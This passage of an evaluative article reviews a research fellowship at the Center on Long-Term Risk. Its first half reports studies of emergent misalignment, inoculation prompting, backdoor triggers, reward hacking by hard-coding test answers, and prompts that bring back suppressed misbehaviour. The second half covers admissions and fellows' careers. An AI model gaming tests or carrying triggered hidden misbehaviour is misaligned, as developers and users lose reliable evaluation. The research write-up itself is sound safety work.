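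For the main control, Woodruff had the assistant express popular tastes in the same contexts and just as strongly. Four more datasets used longer answers and varied both the popularity of the taste and the strength of feeling. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Both accounts of the control show that unpopularity increased misalignment, but they differ slightly on the effect of popular tastes. Woodruff found "notably lower" misalignment after training on them, whereas a later paper by Tan, Woodruff and others reports none.

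A model trained on insecure code may have learned to harm users in one setting and carried the habit into others. A fondness for recorder solos harms nobody, so there is no such habit to carry over. A persona explanation fits better. Training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character is speaking, and in human writing, people who announce terrible taste with relish may often enjoy shocking others. A reader of the post proposed testing this with the same tastes "sheepishly expressed". Woodruff's mild versions come close to that test, although mildness is not the same as embarrassment, and they still caused misalignment.

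Another reader asked whether the model had become evil or just contrary, since the flat-earth theory is unpopular too. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no questions on which the popular answer is harmful or the unpopular one is right. The practical warning holds either way, because a developer who screened training data for harmful content would let this dataset through. Evans's team made the same point by training a model on 90 innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, after which the model began to identify as Hitler.

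### Inoculation prompting

The fellowship's most widely used result is inoculation prompting, a method for preventing such changes. Tan writes on CLR's fellowship page that it developed from work done in the 2025 round. Three of that year's four fellows co-wrote the paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which has seven authors. Tan led the project and ran most of the experiments, Woodruff contributed the data on tastes, and Arun Jose gave early ideas and feedback.

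The paper's simplest example goes as follows:

1. The researchers took maths word problems and rewrote the worked answers in Spanish, in capital letters.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples. It then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals, as one would expect.
3. They started again with a fresh copy and put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, leaving the problems and answers as they were.
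4. They removed the sentence and asked the unrelated questions. The model now replied in English, still often in capitals.

The model had never seen an English answer in capitals during this training. Asking for the unwanted trait during training had kept the model from adopting it afterwards. A repetition with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B gives exact figures, here for a test in which the prompt asked the model to be helpful and concise:

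| Trait requested during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The result depends on the test prompt. Without the request to be concise, the 75 per cent falls to 35.

For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or Woodruff's tastes, while the models still learned each narrow behaviour. On insecure code, a more specific instruction telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched version that didn't mention the error did not.

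The method also worked against a *backdoor*, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing a trigger with 6,000 secure ones. The trigger largely stopped working when they used an instruction saying that the assistant is malicious only when "an unusual token" appears, even though the instruction did not name the trigger. In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained on about 30,000 lists of numbers written by an owl-loving copy of the model. It then named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Instructions that mentioned owls, including one about hating them, prevented this increase.

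Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training answers are to the model. Fine-tuning raises the probability *p* that the model gives to each training answer. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, and the push on the model's score for that answer is proportional to 1 − *p*. For illustration, the choice of language can be treated as a single step with invented probabilities. If the model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, the error is 4.6 and the push is 0.99. If the instruction already makes it answer in Spanish 95 per cent of the time, both are about 0.05. Training then pushes the model only weakly towards Spanish but still strongly towards capitals.

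One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice", and Bob kept speaking Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, Bob switched to German. So the instruction protected the model only if it already made German answers more likely. The owl result fits less well, since an instruction to hate owls should not make a love of them less surprising. It is also unclear why "You are malicious" worked almost perfectly and "You are evil" much less well.

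### Reward hacking and use at Anthropic

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a group that included members of Anthropic's separate fellows programme, published the same idea in the same month in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on cheating solutions to programming problems. For example, if a problem asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor and the test case is 10, a cheating solution just returns 2. When the training prompts requested code that works only on the given test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less. With two of the four such instructions, it did better than the original model, presumably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python.

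Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. This gives developers an easy way to choose an instruction, but small changes in wording can still have large effects. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

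Both papers used fine-tuning on fixed examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and reward hacking usually arises during this kind of training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it cut the misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. It is unusual for a project that began in a two-month fellowship to enter a leading company's methods so directly, but because Anthropic did parallel work, it is hard to say how much credit belongs to CLR.

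### Replications and failures in 2026

The basic effect has held up. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models of 6.9 billion parameters.

The explanation has held up less well, and some of the criticism came from CLR. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) re-examined a method they had helped to develop. They suspected that a model may associate everything it learns with any fixed phrase in the training prompts, so that all of it weakens when the phrase is absent. In several of their seven set-ups, some irrelevant prompts did suppress traits. For example, a chess-player persona partly suppressed the misalignment from training on bad medical advice. When they replaced the single instruction with thousands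 of rephrasings, the wanted trait returned, but the unwanted one usually did too. On insecure code, only one of two instructions worked, and rephrasing it removed the benefit.

Riché and Warncke concluded that part of the published effect comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, but could not say how much. They used weaker models and only one training run per data point. The study of the 6.9-billion-parameter models also found that relevant instructions worked better than placebo instructions, so the change of prompt can't explain all of the effect.

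Users may also be able to bring the unwanted behaviour back. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues, including Tan, found that harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could do the same. In their most striking case, they used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate a model against the Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers. Nine of ten inoculated models almost never did so without an instruction, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Inoculating with a different instruction left far fewer triggers.

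Training that was more like Anthropic's caused less misalignment. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. The original instruction then triggered wider misalignment in 21.6 per cent of answers if another model had written the training examples, and in 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 per cent to 3.1 per cent when the training data included written reasoning. These differences may help to explain Anthropic's better results, but neither change removed the effect.

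Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop users from triggering the behaviour. They replaced the English instruction with a newly invented token that the developer removes before release, so users can't type it. This worked on reward hacking but failed on flattery and harassment, and they found that it hides the behaviour without deleting it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests one reason for the failure on flattery. A model must give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with a false claim, and inoculated models rarely gave the right answer.

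Inoculation is still useful because a model that misbehaves only after unusual prompts is safer than one that misbehaves by default. But users of a popular system send millions of prompts that its developer never tried, and an ordinary safety test may miss the few that trigger the misbehavior.

### What fine-tuning can show about malice

Together, these experiments show that it is easy to bring out a malicious character in present language models. Training on a few thousand narrow examples can be enough, the examples need not look harmful, and the model can still pass the usual tests afterwards. The experiments also show that developers can influence how a model generalises without changing the answers it is trained on.

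These experiments don't measure how often this will happen in practice, because the researchers chose their data to produce the effect. The measurements are also crude. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues asked eight questions and counted an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 50 out of 100. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model also counts as emergently misaligned by the standard method after training on several ordinary, benign datasets. A low rate of misaligned answers is therefore weak evidence of emergent misalignment without a control like Woodruff's popular tastes.

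A model's answers to questions also may not show how it would act. The Anthropic follow-up is the best evidence on whether emergent misalignment affects actions, because its models learned to cheat in a realistic training process. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. This suggests that emergent misalignment affects what models do as well as what they say.

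None of these experiments directly measures the traits that CLR fears most: spite, which means accepting a loss in order to hurt another, and sadism, which means valuing the suffering itself. A model that recommends fraud or praises a dictator may have neither motive. A motive that vanishes when the prompt changes is also unlikely to drive the lasting, large-scale harm that an s-risk requires. More capable systems may have more stable characters, but experiments on today's models can't show whether those characters would be good or bad.

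CLR has begun to study spite more directly. Its 2025 review described unpublished research on whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In such a game, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so training rewards trying to win and trying to hurt the opponent equally. If the model still hurt its opponent in a new game where doing so brought no benefit, that would be evidence of spite. CLR does not attribute this research to the fellowship. Its incomplete list of fellows' projects includes no experiments from the 2024 round and none so far from 2026.

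## Admissions, survey answers and later careers

CLR runs the fellowship mainly to help fellows with their careers, so their papers and experiments are only part of the evidence on how well it works. CLR has also published admissions figures for the first five rounds, survey results for the first three, and scattered information about what fellows did next.

### Applications and places

The figures below come from CLR's annual reviews and its calls for applications, which often give the numbers for earlier rounds. The cohort size for 2024 comes from CLR's *Team* page, which lists 65 fellows in all.

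| Year | Applications | Offers | Offer rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67 | 11 | 16% | 9 |
| 2021 | 79 | 13 | 16% | 14 |
| 2022 | 81 | 10 | 12% | 9 |
| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 7% | 10 |
| 2024 | 219 | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| 2025 | "record", no figure | no figure | unknown | 4 |
| 2026 | no figure | no figure | unknown | 8 |

The 2021 round had more fellows than offers because it included people who had postponed from 2020. According to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, all 11 people with offers in 2020 accepted, but two of them postponed their fellowship to 2021. Hadrien Pouget was probably one of the two. CLR's team page lists Pouget in the 2020 cohort, but CLR wrote in its review of 2021 that Pouget spent three months there in spring 2021, separately from the 14 summer fellows. If all 13 people with offers in 2021 also accepted, they and the two from 2020 would account for the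 14 summer fellows and Pouget.

Applications more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, while offers stayed between 10 and 13. The biggest jump came in 2023, when CLR couldn't yet tell applicants what it would pay them. CLR doesn't explain the increase, but the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier probably contributed a lot. At least some of the additional applicants were good. A reader who commented on Clifton's review of 2023 quoted a statement, apparently from CLR, that it was surprised by "the high number of good applications" in that year's round.

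The number of places depends mostly on the supply of mentors and, in some years, on money. Before the 2022 round, CLR expected more applications without having much more capacity, and it gave the same reason for planning only two to four offers in 2025. In its review at the end of that year, CLR said it had also kept the cohort small on purpose, to ensure good mentoring and a high "hiring bar". The phrase "hiring bar" suggests that CLR was by then choosing fellows partly as it would choose staff.

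If "record applications" means more than 219, and CLR kept to its maximum of four offers, the offer rate in 2025 was below 2 per cent. This is not comparable with earlier rates, because CLR had shortened the first form, and a shorter form attracts more casual applicants. A low rate is also weak evidence of quality. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that recruits from the same effective altruism community, invited 11 of nearly 665 applicants to its 2021 fellowship and internship programme. CLR's offer rate that year was ten times as high, but few people had heard of s-risks, and many people CLR would have rejected probably never applied.

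### What fellows thought of it

Seven of the nine fellows from 2020 and 10 of the 14 from 2021 answered CLR's feedback survey. CLR posted the results as a comment under its 2022 call for applications. One respondent from 2020 skipped the question "Are you glad that you participated in the fellowship", and all the others gave the top mark of 5, labelled "hell yeah". In 2021, CLR also asked whether fellows would recommend the programme to a friend with a similar background. Nine gave 10 out of 10 and one gave 9.

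The most ambitious question was how good a use of time the fellowship had been compared with what the fellow would otherwise have done.

| Value compared with the alternative | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 times | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 times | 3 | 4 |
| 10 to 30 times | 3 | 3 |
| More than 30 times | 1 | 1 |
| Skipped the question | 0 | 1 |
| Did not return the survey | 2 | 4 |

Eight of the 16 respondents said the fellowship was at least 10 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Both rounds lasted three months, so, taken literally, these answers mean the summer was worth at least two and a half years of the alternative. That is possible for someone who found a career through the fellowship, but hard to believe for half the respondents.

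CLR itself suggested that the high numbers may partly reflect the answer options. Fellows could choose "about as valuable", one of four grades above it or one of four below. Someone who just meant "a lot better" might have picked the third grade up, which meant 10 to 30 times as valuable. The scale also reached further up than down, from less than a tenth as valuable as the alternative to more than 30 times as valuable.

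Ratings of a CLR retreat give some support to this suspicion. Participants in the October 2022 retreat, which was for people interested in s-risks, rated it on average 8.1 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, according to CLR's review of that year. A retreat and a three-month fellowship both got multiples of this size, so the question probably measures enthusiasm better than value.

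CLR named two further weaknesses. The 2021 survey was not anonymous, although fellows could leave out their names and one did. In both years, several respondents were working for CLR, receiving a grant from it or on trial there at the time, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. The 2020 survey was anonymous and its answers were just as favourable, so the lack of anonymity in 2021 may not have mattered much, but anonymity doesn't offer much protection with seven respondents in a small organisation.

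For 2022, CLR gave only averages, without the number of respondents. Fellows averaged 4.8 out of 5 for how glad they were to have taken part and 9.5 out of 10 for how willing they were to recommend the programme, both slightly lower than in 2021. Participants in CLR's S-Risk Intro Fellowship, a separate programme, averaged 8.6 on the same recommendation question. CLR's participants evidently don't give top marks to everything, which makes the summer fellowship's scores a bit more credible.

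I trust the simplest result most. Even if the six people who didn't return the first two surveys and the one who skipped the question were all disappointed, 16 of 23 fellows chose the highest answer for how glad they were to have taken part. Their later jobs are better evidence than these answers of whether the summer changed what they did afterwards.

### From fellow to staff

In its first years, the fellowship was CLR's main way of trying out researchers. CLR reported that 48 people applied for a permanent research post in 2020. It made three offers, two of them to people who had already started the fellowship. In 2021, 64 people applied. By February 2022, CLR had made one offer and was considering two more, and all three candidates had completed the fellowship before CLR decided. CLR told 2022 applicants for research posts that it might offer them a place on the fellowship instead of the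 usual work trial, especially if they had little experience.

The first cohort, in 2020, supplied the most staff. CLR reported that the round led directly to at least four hires and two grants, and considered this a good sign of success. The names of its new researchers that year match four of the fellows: Emery Cooper, Jia Yuan Loke, Alex Lyzhov and Julian Stastny. None of them is on the current team. Anthony DiGiovanni, another 2020 fellow, first received a grant from the CLR Fund, CLR's grant programme, and now leads CLR's research on safe Pareto improvements.

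CLR's accounts of the 2021 cohort differ. CLR wrote in its review of the year that three fellows had joined in permanent positions, but in its call for the next round it wrote that it had offered permanent positions to two of the 14, work trials to two and grants to two. One of the trials may have led to a job between the two counts, or CLR may have included DiGiovanni among the three, since he had been a fellow a year earlier and was on the research staff by 2022. CLR's 2022 review lists only two people from the 2021 cohort among its researchers, Nicolas Macé and Tristan Cook.

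Later rounds produced fewer hires, but some of those hired rose quickly. Mia Taylor, a fellow in 2022, became interim research director within three years. Niels Warncke, a fellow in 2024, was leading CLR's experimental research by the end of 2025. Cook is managing director and DiGiovanni leads work on safe Pareto improvements, so former fellows now hold the top job and lead both main lines of research. Two more former fellows, James Faville from 2022 and Matt Hampton from 2025, are research affiliates. None of the ten fellows from 2023 is on CLR's current team, possibly because CLR was short of money that year.

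CLR has found it harder to keep former fellows than to recruit them. Macé accepted a full-time post after the 2021 round but is no longer on the team. Taylor is now a research fellow at Forethought, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor* page, but remains a CLR trustee. Daniel Tan, the only fellow CLR hired from the 2025 round, has been on sabbatical since May 2026 to work with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. CLR says the move may become permanent.

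On its general fellowship page, CLR writes that most of the researchers it hired "over the last four years" had been fellows. The current team doesn't clearly support this. Of its six staff researchers, only DiGiovanni and Warncke are former fellows, and DiGiovanni was already there in 2022. Vili Kohonen, who joined in June 2026, was never a fellow. The claim could still be true if it counts researchers who have left, such as Taylor and Tan, or CLR may have written the sentence some years ago and not updated it.

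Former fellows have also trained new ones. *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2024* (2024), that year's call for applications, lists eight mentors, five of whom had been fellows themselves: DiGiovanni, Macé, Taylor, Stastny and Cook. This is a benefit to a charity whose growth depends on mentors, and it would not be reflected in a count of papers. But much of the teaching therefore came from people who had learned the subject at CLR, in a field where few outsiders can correct them.

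### Careers elsewhere

CLR told donors in its 2022 review that the fellowship had been a "springboard" for junior researchers who moved on to other organisations concerned with the long-term future. It named the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. CLR added in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed how much it had affected these careers.

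The careers themselves are real enough. Hjalmar Wijk, a 2022 fellow, went to ARC and then led work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on which of those abilities pose the greatest risks. Michael Aird, from the first round, was a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities by 2022. David Udell moved on to shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values. Lewis Hammond, a 2021 fellow, began working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation while finishing a doctorate. (CLR's fellowship page places the doctorate at the University of London and its review of 2021 at Oxford. Oxford is more likely, since the degree is a DPhil.)

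Some of these fellows stayed close to CLR or went back to earlier work. Hammond joined the Cooperative AI Foundation while three CLR employees were setting it up, with a $15 million commitment that another foundation had made partly on CLR's advice. Francis Rhys Ward had begun a PhD at Imperial College London before the fellowship and returned to it afterward. Megan Kinniment and Julia Karbing received grants from the CLR Fund, Kinniment for self-study and Karbing for self-study and community building. Of the seven former fellows quoted on CLR's fellowship page, all but Hammond and Ward went on to a job at CLR or a grant from its fund.

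CLR's influence is also hard to separate from that of other programmes. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, writes in its *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* that Wijk had been a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as well as at CLR. Wijk and Karbing both held Open Philanthropy's two-year Century Fellowship, which Karbing used to start the AI Safety Hub, an organisation that helps build up the field. Open Philanthropy's short biography of Karbing mentions running Effective Altruism Oxford but leaves out CLR. This omission proves little about what Karbing learned at CLR, though it suggests that the summer wasn't the obvious turning point.

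Tan's case raises the same difficulty. Before the 2025 fellowship, Tan had already led a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on steering language models through their internal activity, as ML Anthology's *Tan, Daniel* page shows. Tan had also helped discover emergent misalignment. MATS, a larger mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan and colleagues as the work of a MATS fellow. Tan credits the CLR fellowship with developing the idea, and both programmes may have a fair claim to it. But someone with that record would very likely have had a research career without either.

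Other fellows had ties to CLR before they applied. Rory Svarc had a grant from the CLR Fund in 2020 and became a fellow in 2021. Nisan Stiennon had one in 2021 and became a fellow in 2022. Miranda Zhang had one in 2022, for living expenses while considering careers, and became a fellow in 2024. Guillaume Corlouer, also a 2024 fellow, had written a report with Cook two years earlier. Because of these earlier ties, any later job they took can't be credited to the eight-week fellowship alone.

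Warncke is a better example of a career that the fellowship changed. According to CLR, Warncke described it as a first serious encounter with s-risks and a place to learn "how to do good empirical research". Warncke had been a machine learning engineer and was in charge of CLR's experiments a little over a year later. But a few such cases don't show how common they are. In its 2022 review, CLR gave destinations for only three of that year's nine fellows (Udell, Wijk and Taylor) and left out the other six, including Alan Chan.

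CLR could roughly estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing what fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place were doing three years later. It already has information on those applicants, because every year it interviews more people than it accepts, and in recent rounds it has paid candidates for test work before the interview. With about ten fellows a year, a single round would show almost nothing, but six or seven rounds together might be enough. Even a simple count of fellows' outcomes would help. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of the more than 200 people in its fellows programme have published work from it, and CLR has no equivalent figure. Because CLR keeps much of its research internal, a publication rate would understate what its fellows produce, and the share still working on s-risks or AI safety would be a fairer measure.

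### Testimonials and outside assessments

The two best-known endorsements of the fellowship come from people who took part in it. Aird, a fellow in 2020, reported learning a lot about research, long-term strategy and AI risk, and drawing on CLR's example when helping to design another research fellowship. Kokotajlo, a former CLR researcher who mentored fellows, called the programme "high quality" and said it had produced "many great alumni".

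CLR published both in the appendix to its 2022 review, which it also used to appeal for at least $750,000 during a funding shortfall. Two outsiders quoted there wrote about CLR as a whole and did not mention the fellowship. Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy said that CLR had shown competence at producing new knowledge on what seemed to be the most important areas for reducing future suffering. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress that an outsider could recognise, and would deserve a fuller endorsement if it spent less effort on "obvious dead-ends". Soares was still glad that CLR existed, since nobody else was even trying to do its job.

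A charity asking for money chooses whom to quote, so these statements can't replace a review. Soares's is the most informative of the four because CLR had good reason to leave it out. However, it covers research up to 2022, and Soares did not say which lines of work were dead ends.

No funder or independent reviewer appears to have published an assessment of the fellowship. Grants to CLR are indirect evidence at best. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists CLR as a past grantee of that foundation, which gave away around $30 million in 2025. But Jonas Vollmer co-founded both organisations, and some CLR staff advise the foundation on its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is less closely tied to CLR. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, CLR received $200,000 through the fund in 2025 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The entry gives no reasons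 for the grant, and the money went to CLR as a whole, which had four fellows that year.
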